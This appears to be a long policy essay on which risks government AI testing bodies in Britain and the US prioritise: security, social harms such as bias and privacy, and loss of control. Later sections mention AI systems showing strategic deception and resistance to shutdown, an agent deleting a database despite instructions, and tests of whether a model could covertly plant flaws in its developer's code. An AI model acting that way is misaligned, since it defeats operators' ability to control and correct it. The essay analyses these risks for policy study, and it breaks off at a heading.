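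To test Kyle's claim about public opinion fairly, a pollster would describe the institute and its budget, explain which other bodies deal with each risk, and ask people to divide the money between security risks, social harms and loss of control. The explanation matters because, as in the worked example, respondents who think a regulator already tests for bias may give bias testing less money than those who know nobody does. Without such evidence, Kyle's claim is only an assertion and adds little to his case for narrowing the remit.

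### What classification does to priorities

Classification makes it harder for officials to defend a priority with evidence and for critics to dispute it. Outsiders know that only cyber capability counts under Executive Order 14409, but not how much capability meets the threshold or how officials measure it. They can argue that biological risks should count too, as Bearman does, but they cannot judge whether the government's cyber threshold is sensible.

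The public may not see some important choices at all. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. It also cited a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that officials would examine only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. If that is correct, it is a significant choice, because a cheap model that is nearly as good at hacking as the top ones may reach more criminals. There may be a good reason for the exemption, but officials have not explained it publicly.

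In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported in September that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued over the undisclosed framework. The government soon released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

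The order also gives one agency, the NSA, a lot of authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. This is a fair criticism, although the NSA shares the job of setting the standard with the Treasury and CISA. A mistake in the benchmark could go unnoticed for a long time if the people applying it had also designed it and nobody else could see it.

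The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the department.

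That working relationship is also a weakness of the proposal. The assessors would be independent of AI companies but would depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They could probably still catch technical errors, but they would find it harder to say that the government was testing for the wrong risks.

Bearman also wants outside evaluators, in his case because government staff may be unable to keep up with the number of new models. He proposes standards for giving qualified third parties access. Either plan would spread sensitive information to more organisations, and the Congressional Research Service already warns that attackers could target the model details and threat data gathered in federal systems.

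There is a reasonable case for secrecy. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Semafor adds that early access could give the United States a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of later models' training data, as with DualChem.

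These arguments justify hiding the test questions, the detailed results and the flaws that a model finds, but they do much less to justify hiding the general reasons for choosing a risk. Hickok complains that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also argues that the order treats data and AI almost entirely as a matter of cybercrime and so sidesteps privacy and surveillance. A summary could address that complaint without helping an attacker.

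In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds for restricted technology, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the capabilities or the amount of computing power that would trigger a review.

The comparison has limits, because a company can count the bits in an encryption key but has to run tests to find out how well a model hacks. Computing power is easier to measure than hacking ability, but it only roughly indicates danger, and a small model built for hacking could fall below the threshold. Still, a public threshold would give developers some warning that their model faced a review, and would let critics challenge where the government had set it.

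## The case for putting security risks first

A secret threshold is easier to accept if the risk behind it clearly deserves priority. Ministers, officials and policy researchers have each given some of the reasons why security risks do. In its strongest form, their argument has six premises:

1. Advanced AI could help people cause harm that is very severe and hard to reverse, such as an epidemic or the failure of essential services.
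2. A government should prevent harm of that kind before it deals with harm that is smaller or that it can put right later.
3. Only the state has the threat intelligence and security clearances that some of the necessary tests require.
4. Developers cannot reliably judge these risks by themselves.
5. A small programme does better work if it has only a few subjects.
6. Other bodies already deal with bias, free speech and similar concerns.

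If all six premises are true, government testers should spend most of their effort on security risks and leave most social harms to others. The second premise is a value judgement, and the other five are factual claims that evidence could count against.

### The evidence for and against the premises

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger US centre, cites warnings from scientists and executives of "catastrophic risks on a global scale". It notes that evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and that AI-enhanced voice phishing (scam phone calls) rose by 442% in 2024. The Claude result is a good reason to test further, but it does not show that the model could give such help. Voice phishing usually costs its victims money,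 so its rise is weak evidence of irreversible harm.

It would count against the claim about severity if, in trials, novices with a model got no further with real laboratory work than novices with a search engine, or if there were evidence that defenders who use AI can fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

Someone who puts irreversible harm first could still choose a different list of risks. Suicide is irreversible, and the specialists who met in Singapore in May 2026 noted that language models have been involved in some suicides. To put weapons ahead of these deaths, advocates of a security focus have to give extra weight to harm that strikes many people at once, which is reasonable but is a further value judgement.

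The case for relying on the state's knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons and classified networks. CAISI says the TRAINS taskforce also covered radiological security and conventional military capabilities. But under the mandate on NIST's website, CAISI is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Officials' security clearances are therefore a better argument for giving the NSA a role than for CAISI's own priorities.

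Organisations outside government also do more of this work than the premise suggests. Scale AI built DualChem, and SecureBio designs biological tests for both the US centre and the EU. The premise would look much weaker if evaluators without clearances, given the same access to a model, repeatedly found the dangers that government teams found. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI developers' reports on themselves cannot replace independent assessments when national security is at stake. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says developers keep much of what they know secret because they are competing. It wants a government team that can produce "answers the market won't", such as whether AI systems already installed in classified government networks have exploitable flaws.

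Distrust of developers' own testing is a good argument for government testing in general, but it does not favour security tests in particular, because it applies to social harms too. A company whose chatbot is popular partly because users become attached to it has little incentive to look for emotional dependence. The argument would also be hard to defend if government testers rarely found anything that developers had missed. The record so far is mixed, since companies credit the UK institute in their safety documents with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none.

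Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, has argued for limiting the number of subjects. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he describes the Biden administration's approach to AI as "everything is everything" and says it made "measured, technically focused prioritization" impossible. The Institute for Progress's budget estimates give this some support. It thinks that on $26 million a year, the US centre could run its core tests for weapons risks, cyber vulnerabilities, Chinese propaganda and back doors, but would have to neglect many of its other duties.

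The same estimates suggest that a short list need not be permanent. Most of the early technical work goes into building tests, which can then run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre could later move staff to new priorities. Refuting the premise would require a broader programme that did equally good work on each subject with the same money per subject. The UK institute has six research areas and a strong reputation, but its budget is about eight times the US centre's, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of breadth from that of money.

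The claim that other bodies handle bias and speech is the easiest to check. It is wrong wherever a frontier model could cause a serious social harm that no other body has the access, skills and duty to test for. Kyle named two programmes in his letter but did not say that either tests frontier models, so the letter does not establish the claim.

### The British and American versions

The British government takes a broad view of security risks, which includes fraud as well as chemical weapons. Its press release announcing the institute's new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described national security and protection from crime as "founding principles" of the country's approach to AI. Most frauds are not catastrophes, so severity alone cannot explain why fraud is included. Ministers seem to be relying on another value judgement, that a state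 has a special duty to protect its citizens from people who set out to harm them.

This duty does not cover a social harm that nobody intended, however many people it affects. It does not obviously cover loss of control either, but the British version includes it. Kyle's letter ended with a warning about risks from the models themselves. The institute's first grant fund then offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on topics including human oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

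Ministers also presented security as good for growth, because people who trust AI are more likely to use it. On the day the institute was renamed, they announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The government was seeking business benefits from a company whose models its institute tested, which is another reason for the institute to publish its findings.

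The Trump administration gives more weight to competition. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". This is odd, because he was also telling a testing centre to concentrate on national security. He may have meant that the government should test for security risks but not use the results to justify rules for American companies.

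Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not claim that other bodies would handle bias. His reference to censorship suggests that he did not want the government to do some of this work at all. If so, evidence of a gap in testing for social harms would not change his mind, although it should worry supporters of the British version of the argument.

The administration also rejects licensing. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 proposed what it called a voluntary scheme for the government to screen AI products before release, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump postponed the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. The version he signed less than two weeks later kept voluntary early access but ruled out licensing. The order's opening section, in the Federal Register, says the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

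This position is coherent if compulsory tests would slow American companies enough for China to take the lead, which would also harm US security. But it fits poorly with the premise that the harm could be catastrophic. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, letting its developer decline a test is a large risk to take for the sake of speed.

Officials departed from a voluntary approach once they were alarmed. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns. Under a licensing system, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what those concerns were likely to be.

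### The proposal for a larger centre

Many policy researchers accept the case for security but think the US centre is too small and its powers too weak. Early in Trump's second term, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommended a federal agency dedicated to "specific, realistic risks relating to national security and public safety harms". The Federation of American Scientists has a more detailed plan for a centre it calls "CAISI+", with a mandate for "large-scale AI risks".

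CAISI+ would do three main jobs. It would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception or seeking power. It would fund and carry out research on how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control. It would also advise the president in an emergency. The director could put threat assessments in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call urgent meetings of senior national security officials.

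The federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Much of the plan concerns a secure computing facility. Some tests require direct access to a model's weights, so the government would need its own copy, which a hostile state might try to steal. The federation therefore wants a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by foreign governments. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

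The Institute for Progress estimated a comparable annual cost of $84 million for the duties the administration had already given the centre. It expects other departments to contribute their knowledge of weapons and does not budget for a high-security facility like the federation's. By either estimate, a serious programme would cost several times the centre's present budget, although both organisations want the centre to grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, close to what the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for a useful centre.

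Under the federation's plan, the White House would also study whether the government needs new legal authority to obtain models, require incident reports or oversee computing power. The administration, by contrast, ruled out licensing before anyone had completed such a study.

CAISI+ would choose risks by the scale of the possible harm, whether or not an enemy was involved, so loss of control fits its mandate without a special exception. Very widespread social harms might qualify under the same principle, but the federation does not list discrimination, privacy or emotional dependence as subjects for the centre. To justify leaving them out, the federation would also need to argue that the centre should cover few subjects and that other bodies can handle the rest.

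Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise think the administration's list is too short. They told Rosen and O'Brien that the threshold for covered models should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research without human help. O'Brien also wants the government to examine models that companies use only internally. Companies often use their most capable systems in-house long before releasing them, so a test tied to release could come too late.

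### Whether a narrow remit helps a programme survive

There is also a political argument for a narrow remit. Politicians of any party want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, whereas tests for bias or misinformation can make a programme look partisan. Developers may also be more willing to hand over models to a body that studies only security. On this view, a narrower programme is worth accepting because it is more likely to survive a change of government.

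Events in Washington in 2025 seem at first to support this. That February, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the US institute in mass firings of probationary staff. The institute's employees had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Almost all of them were on probation, so the firings could have ended the institute. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball wrote that the threat did not materialise, and used the episode to argue that the government should keep the ability to test whether malicious people could use AI to cause catastrophic harm.

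Four months later, Lutnick gave the institute a new name and a narrower mandate. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission". He credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public.

However, much of that support came before the narrow mandate. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, written in the last weeks of the previous Congress, said that leading AI developers were already asking for a law to make the institute permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed, under Biden, to give it their models. Britain's institute survived a change of governing party in July 2024 with its broad remit intact, seven months before Kyle narrowed it. So a broad remit did not prevent either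 institute from winning cooperation. Narrowing it may have helped in Washington mainly because the new administration disliked its predecessor's priorities.

Events in 2026 count against the argument. The centre had the narrow mandate, but it lost two directors in about three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and included the Commerce Department but not the centre, NDTV noted. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, the Associated Press reported.

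A broader remit might not have prevented any of this. The first director lost his job partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had little to do with what the centre tested. But the security focus may have made the centre easier to push aside. No agency as powerful as the NSA or CISA was competing to test chatbots for emotional dependence. Both agencies have larger budgets and more influence than the centre, and they have an obvious claim to lead AI testing once officials see it mainly as a matter of cyber attack. The administration gave both leading roles in Executive Order 14409.

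The effect on cooperation is uncertain too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the narrower centre, which supports the argument. But developers saw from the restrictions on Anthropic that a security concern could lose them weeks of business, perhaps more than an embarrassing finding about bias would. Britain's narrow remit also did not guarantee it access to new American models in September 2026.

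It is too early to tell from the US whether a narrow remit would survive a change of government, because the centre has had a narrow remit only under Trump. A law would protect the remit better. The Center for AI Policy warned in 2024 that a department could change or abolish the institute's role by itself, and Lutnick did change it the following year. The Federation of American Scientists suggests an initial authorisation of five years, with an independent review after three.

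Such a law could protect a broad list of risks as well as a narrow one, so the political argument partly depends on which list Congress would be more willing to pass. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to authorise the centre. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, also wrote a wider draft AI law with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes that draft as bipartisan. This is modest evidence that a centre focused on security can win support from both parties, but Congress has not yet passed a law authorising it.

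## The case for testing social harms as well

Ministers who favour a short list of security risks argue partly that other bodies already deal with bias and similar concerns. Critics of the British renaming doubted this from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that the government would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" and could not tell whether ministers still had a plan for them. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, asked the government who would now monitor bias and had no reply when he published. Kyle's letter, ten days later, only partly answered the question.

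Nine months before the renaming, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that AI safety should mean keeping people and society safe from the whole range of harms that AI systems cause. On that view, a public testing body should look wherever a harm is serious and nobody else has both the means and the motive to look. Discrimination, false information, emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of privacy would all be candidates, alongside weapons. Several arguments support this conclusion, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

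### Harms that are already happening

AI systems already harm people in ordinary ways, whereas a chemical attack planned with a chatbot is still mostly a future risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes people using AI to make sexualised images of women and girls, to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute itself accepts in *Navigating the uncharted* that harms from powerful AI are "already emerging", and that the greatest risks of new technologies usually come from how people deploy them.

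These examples are good evidence that AI harms people now, but weaker evidence that a body that tests frontier models should test for such harm. The best-known Australian and Dutch scandals, over welfare debts and childcare benefits, began years before the release of ChatGPT. Prison profiling typically relies on systems that do one job, which the committee calls task-specific, and testing a general-purpose model would not reveal faults in those systems. The sexualised images are more relevant, because people make them with generative models.

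Social harms become more closely tied to frontier models as companies build more products on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) warns that a failure in one foundation (general-purpose) model could spread to hundreds of applications. If a government tester found a bias in the model before release, the developer could try to correct it once for every product. If the bias were found only after release, each employer or hospital would have to discover it for itself.

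Supporters of a security focus can reply that an epidemic would be far worse than any of these harms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws on a relevant distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr described two ways to value harm. The societal scale concentrates on the chance of an event that kills many people. The individual scale treats each further day that the same person suffers as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use both.

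A testing programme that looks only for catastrophes measures harm only on the societal scale, where a wrongful dismissal, or a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, counts for very little. Starr's distinction is therefore a reason to test for some social harms, but not to stop testing for weapons risks, and it does not determine how to divide the money between them.

Birtwistle also saw a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn public opinion against AI, which would undermine the government's own aim of getting people to adopt it.

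### People who cannot test for themselves

Rejected job applicants usually cannot hire testers, as a bank worried about hackers can, and they may not know that an AI system was used in the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that this lack of awareness is common. It also found that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less money and are less able to prevent harm.

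For *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed research on evaluation and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society in early 2024. It concluded that current evaluations seem to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public or regulators. Developers tend to test performance and the safety problems that could damage their reputation. Outside evaluators struggle to get models or data, and people affected by AI systems rarely help design the tests. The institute suggested that policymakers should require more public participation in creating evaluations and deciding how to act on the results.

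Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these faults are, but the point about incentives is plausible without that evidence. A developer has a commercial reason to check whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack, because it would suffer badly if investigators traced one to the model. It has much less reason to look for a slight bias that keeps many people from getting job interviews and never makes the news.

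There is a similar imbalance between countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists "cross-cultural context" among the gaps in existing evaluations. The UK institute's career-advice test, for example, could not have shown whether a model treats Indian teenagers differently because of caste. The multilingual safety benchmarks that the Singapore Consensus called for would close part of this gap.

A country whose citizens use American models in Tamil or Swahili may have little capacity to test them and no access to them before release. Its government would benefit if better-funded programmes tested for social harms and published the results. British or American staff would need local partners, since a translated English test could miss insults and stereotypes that are obvious to a native speaker.

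### Influence on companies and other governments

Some critics thought the British change would affect what "safety" means elsewhere. Britain had set up the first such institute and helped to lead the international network. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn away from safety and notes that the United States renamed its own institute four months later. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported to an audience of officials in Asia that the British institute would not cover bias. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle linked the change to Britain's refusal that week to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and saw both as signs of the government's priorities.

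Trump had rescinded Biden's order before Kyle spoke, so the order of events does not show that the United States followed Britain. Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with the United States. Other governments have not simply copied the British list. The EU kept fundamental rights in its law, and the Singapore agenda of 2026 includes mental health and child safety.

An effect on companies is easier to imagine, because a developer that wants to impress a government will prepare for the tests the government runs. If developers published fewer results on bias after February 2025, that would be evidence of such an effect. Critics who spoke within hours of the announcement could not have had this evidence, so their argument about influence was a prediction.

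### Secrecy and military use

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that using frontier models in defence itself endangers national security, because they have inherent weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them.

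Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers, but she worried that superficial checks would give the systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation to the standards of safety-critical engineering, "insulated from industry partnerships".

Khlaaf complained that a programme focused on criminal misuse of a model could overlook what might go wrong when the government's own forces use it. She did not mention bias or ask for a longer list. Kyle later described the partnership more narrowly, as work to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. That sounds like testing for weapons knowledge, so Khlaaf may have read too much into the announcement. Still, an institute that works closely with the defence ministry could find it awkward to publish the ministry's mistakes.

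The research behind her statement gives a better reason to test for one social harm in particular, loss of privacy. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a preoccupation with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden the military use of AI for surveillance and targeting. The danger they describe develops in steps:

1. Developers train commercial models on personal data, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers.
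2. An adversary recovers some of that data by sending the model carefully chosen queries, without needing its weights.
3. The adversary uses the data to identify, follow or target people. Members of marginalised groups are especially exposed.

The researchers also describe attacks on the models themselves. Someone could plant malicious material on web pages that developers will collect for training, or a worker hired to rate a model's answers could give corrupt feedback. If armed forces then adapted the model, their version would have the same fault. The researchers conclude that governments may have to keep military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

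Published attacks support their claim that outsiders can extract training data. Their evidence for the last step is weaker. Their main examples are systems such as Lavender, which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza, and they acknowledge that these systems are not foundation models. Even so, testing whether an unreleased model reveals personal data would be useful for both privacy and security.

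Khlaaf made a similar connection in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. xAI's model Grok had praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic content after a change to its standing instructions. She thought the incident showed what can happen when defence agencies skip independent assessment. An armed force has good reason to worry about a model whose behaviour can change so much overnight, even if many people would class antisemitic output as a social harm.

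AI Now also objects to secrecy. Khlaaf and West point out that companies conceal how their models work and that military classification conceals how armed forces use them. Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide how much risk to accept. That decision is hard for the public to make without seeing the measurements. American officials have also withheld information that is not classified. Hale quoted a White House spokesperson who said, of the undisclosed testing framework, that officials were not going to "broadcast" unclassified information "to everyone".

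Test results on discrimination rarely help an attacker, so officials would have less excuse to withhold them. Adding tests for social harms would still not make a secretive programme open.

### Where a wider list would stop

Opponents of a wider remit can fairly say that "social harm" has no natural limit. A programme that tests for discrimination and dependence could also be asked to cover job losses, school essays and electricity use. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrated the problem when it proposed that the UK institute and regulators should be able to demand estimates of a model's energy and water use and information about labour practices. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice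 in using AI.

"Security" is not much more clearly defined. Britain's list of risks runs from chemical weapons to fraud, and the American one includes political bias in Chinese models. A rule for deciding which risks to include would limit either list better than the label "security" does. For example, a programme could take on a social harm only if general-purpose models contribute substantially to it, a test could detect it, and no other body has the necessary access.

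Bias in a model that employers use for hiring would probably pass. Face recognition in public places would not, because it mostly relies on specialised systems. Energy use would also fail, since nobody needs to test a model's answers to find out how much electricity it uses. Emotional dependence is a borderline case, because university researchers can study it without special access. People would still argue over such cases, as they did over the EU's definition of systemic risk, but the arguments would be about evidence and access.

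### Whether a state tester should judge speech

Kyle left freedom of speech out of the institute's focus, saying his department was dealing with it through other work. There is also a serious case, which he did not make, for keeping state testers away from speech altogether. To score a chatbot for misinformation, officials need a list of correct answers, and on a political question that list may be little more than the government's opinion. A developer that wants the government's goodwill or its business might adjust its model to match. The next government could then change the answers. In this way the state could influence what millions of people read without banning anything.

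The US centre already came close to this when it counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in the output of DeepSeek's models. It had a security mandate at the time, so limiting a centre to security does not prevent the problem.

Most tests for social harms do not require officials to judge opinions. The career-advice test compared how a model treated two teenagers who differed in one respect. A privacy test checks whether a model reveals someone's address, and a study of dependence follows how users are doing. Even tests for false information can keep to questions that have a settled answer, such as the date of an election or the safe dose of a medicine. Testers can also measure how far a model shifts people's views without deciding which view is right, much as the UK institute's human influence team studies persuasion.

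The objection holds for contested political claims, and a state tester should leave them alone. That has a drawback. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, told The Independent that if the government ignored what data companies use to train models, it risked "outsourcing those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms". He is right that somebody will make these decisions. But fact-checkers, academics and journalists can scrutinise the companies' choices in public and, unlike the government, they do not decide which companies get government contracts.

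### What a small staff can do

Adding subjects could also spread a small team too thinly. Advocates of a wider list can partly answer this objection, because a psychologist who studies lonely users would not otherwise be writing cyber tests. The subjects compete mainly for money, computing time and managers' attention.

The cost of good tests is a harder problem for advocates of testing social harms. An automated test for bias is cheap, but the Ada Lovelace Institute considers current methods "particularly poorly suited" to assessing AI's effects on minoritised communities. It also argues that testers cannot judge safety without looking at the finished product, its users and its setting. If the institute is right, cheap tests will miss much of the harm, and testers will need to do fieldwork in places such as hospitals and job centres to find it.

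The institute acknowledged the expense, noting that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run effectively and suggesting that industry fees or levies might be necessary. Britain could plausibly pay for some of this work from the extra money it announced for its own testing institute in October 2026. The much smaller US centre could not do so without giving up tests for weapons risks, so the objection about staff is much stronger there.

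### One body or two

People who want governments to test for social harms disagree about who should do it. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed expanding the role of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which would work with sector regulators to test AI products in use, including systems that are not at the frontier. One suggested test subject was Red Box, an AI tool the government was trying out on its own staff. The safety institute and the regulators would gain legal powers to obtain models and training data, and to block releases.

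The Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a new regulator. It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators with some responsibility for AI.

| Who | What they want | Which body would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024 | Tests of AI products in use, with legal powers over access and release | The UK institute, with sector regulators |
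| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | An AI Bill and stronger protection against discrimination and loss of privacy | A new regulator, alongside the UK institute |
| Khlaaf, 2025 | Independent evaluation of frontier AI for defence | No particular body, but one insulated from industry partnerships |

The UK institute already has the engineers and usually has the models, so it could run a bias test on an unreleased model in the same week as a cyber test. A new regulator could operate separately from defence and hire people who know discrimination law. If Parliament gave it powers to demand developers' models, it would not need to stay on good terms with them. Without those powers, it would be worse placed than the institute because it would have neither the models nor working relationships with developers.

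The government has so far chosen neither course. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had announced no plan for the broad range of current risks and had said their promised AI Bill was about "tomorrow's models, not today's". In other evidence published by Parliament, a government witness said that existing equality and data protection law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method. The witness added that the AI Security Institute complements the regulators by providing a deeper understanding of models before deployment. However, the regulators will probably get little of that help with discrimination, because Kyle told the institute not to focus on bias.

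## The case for giving loss of control its own priority

A third group thinks that lists of security risks and social harms can both miss damage that starts with the model's own behaviour. It worries most about a capable AI agent causing serious harm while pursuing a task its operator approved, with no attacker involved. The group wants governments to give loss of control its own tests and staff, rather than cover it only as a by-product of testing for misuse.

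A security evaluation usually assumes that someone wants to do harm and measures how much a model would help them. When there is no such person, the evaluator has to ask whether the model would take a harmful step that nobody requested and whether its operators would notice in time to stop it, neither of which a hacking score measures.

The Center for AI Policy made this argument in the week of the British renaming. It objected that the institute's new list covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", although AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. It expected people to hand more and more decisions to such systems, and feared malfunctions in water supplies, electricity grids, financial markets and war. The Center did not much mind the new name, and told American policymakers they could copy it as long as their own institute kept working on both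 misuse and technical faults.

### Where the programmes stand

The Center's fears about Britain proved exaggerated. Three months later, the AI Security Institute listed autonomous systems among its six risk areas. The team for that area studies whether frontier models share human values closely enough, or are controlled well enough, that they will not attempt something catastrophic or cannot carry it out. The team planned to test, among other things, whether a model could plant security flaws in its own developer's code without staff noticing.

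The EU's code makes it compulsory to consider loss of control, while the US centre's mandate does not name it. Some American legislators do name it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that a California law, Senate Bill 53, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

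### Apollo Research's argument

Stix and her co-authors work at Apollo Research, which built the insider-trading demonstration for the Bletchley summit. Apollo specialises in loss-of-control risks and would probably benefit if governments gave them priority, but its report describes the difficulties frankly.

Experts do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Read literally, the EU code's definition could cover a model that cheats on a test today, because its user cannot reliably direct it. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude every product now on sale. A programme using the first definition could start counting cases at once, while one using the second would have to look for early signs of something that has not happened.

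To find out what researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then proposed three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can stop easily | A coding agent deletes a company's database despite instructions to change nothing |
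| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at high cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm on the largest scale | Human extinction |

A threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic losses, which the researchers adapted from a US government assessment of national risks, separates the first two categories. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the middle category and four in the last. The researchers therefore reserve "loss of control" for the two higher categories and say that nothing so far qualifies.

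This exercise clarifies how people use the term, but it is not evidence that any of the scenarios will occur, and the researchers give no probabilities. Their graph of severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) also conveys less than it seems to, because they used the same cost estimate for both.

Stix and colleagues argue for preparing now because they think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. AI systems will probably become more capable, they argue, and companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to use them in important settings, with wider access and fewer checks. They say society will then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its operators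 do not share, or a plain malfunction. Even if researchers solved misalignment, they could not guarantee that a malfunction would never occur.

The argument's weak point is the word "eventually", which could mean a decade or a century. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a century, but less than a 10% chance within a decade. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that a government should spend this year's testing budget on biological weapons risks. The conclusion also depends on people continuing to give AI systems dangerous levels of access, which they could stop doing.

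Researchers do not yet agree on which abilities and tendencies would let a model cause loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on things that people can already control, such as where an organisation uses an AI system and what tools and permissions it gives the system. They also want rigorous tests before deployment, designed for the particular setting. A government that followed this advice would spend less time giving models general scores and more time checking, for example, what an agent could reach if a power company installed it.

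### The incidents of 2026

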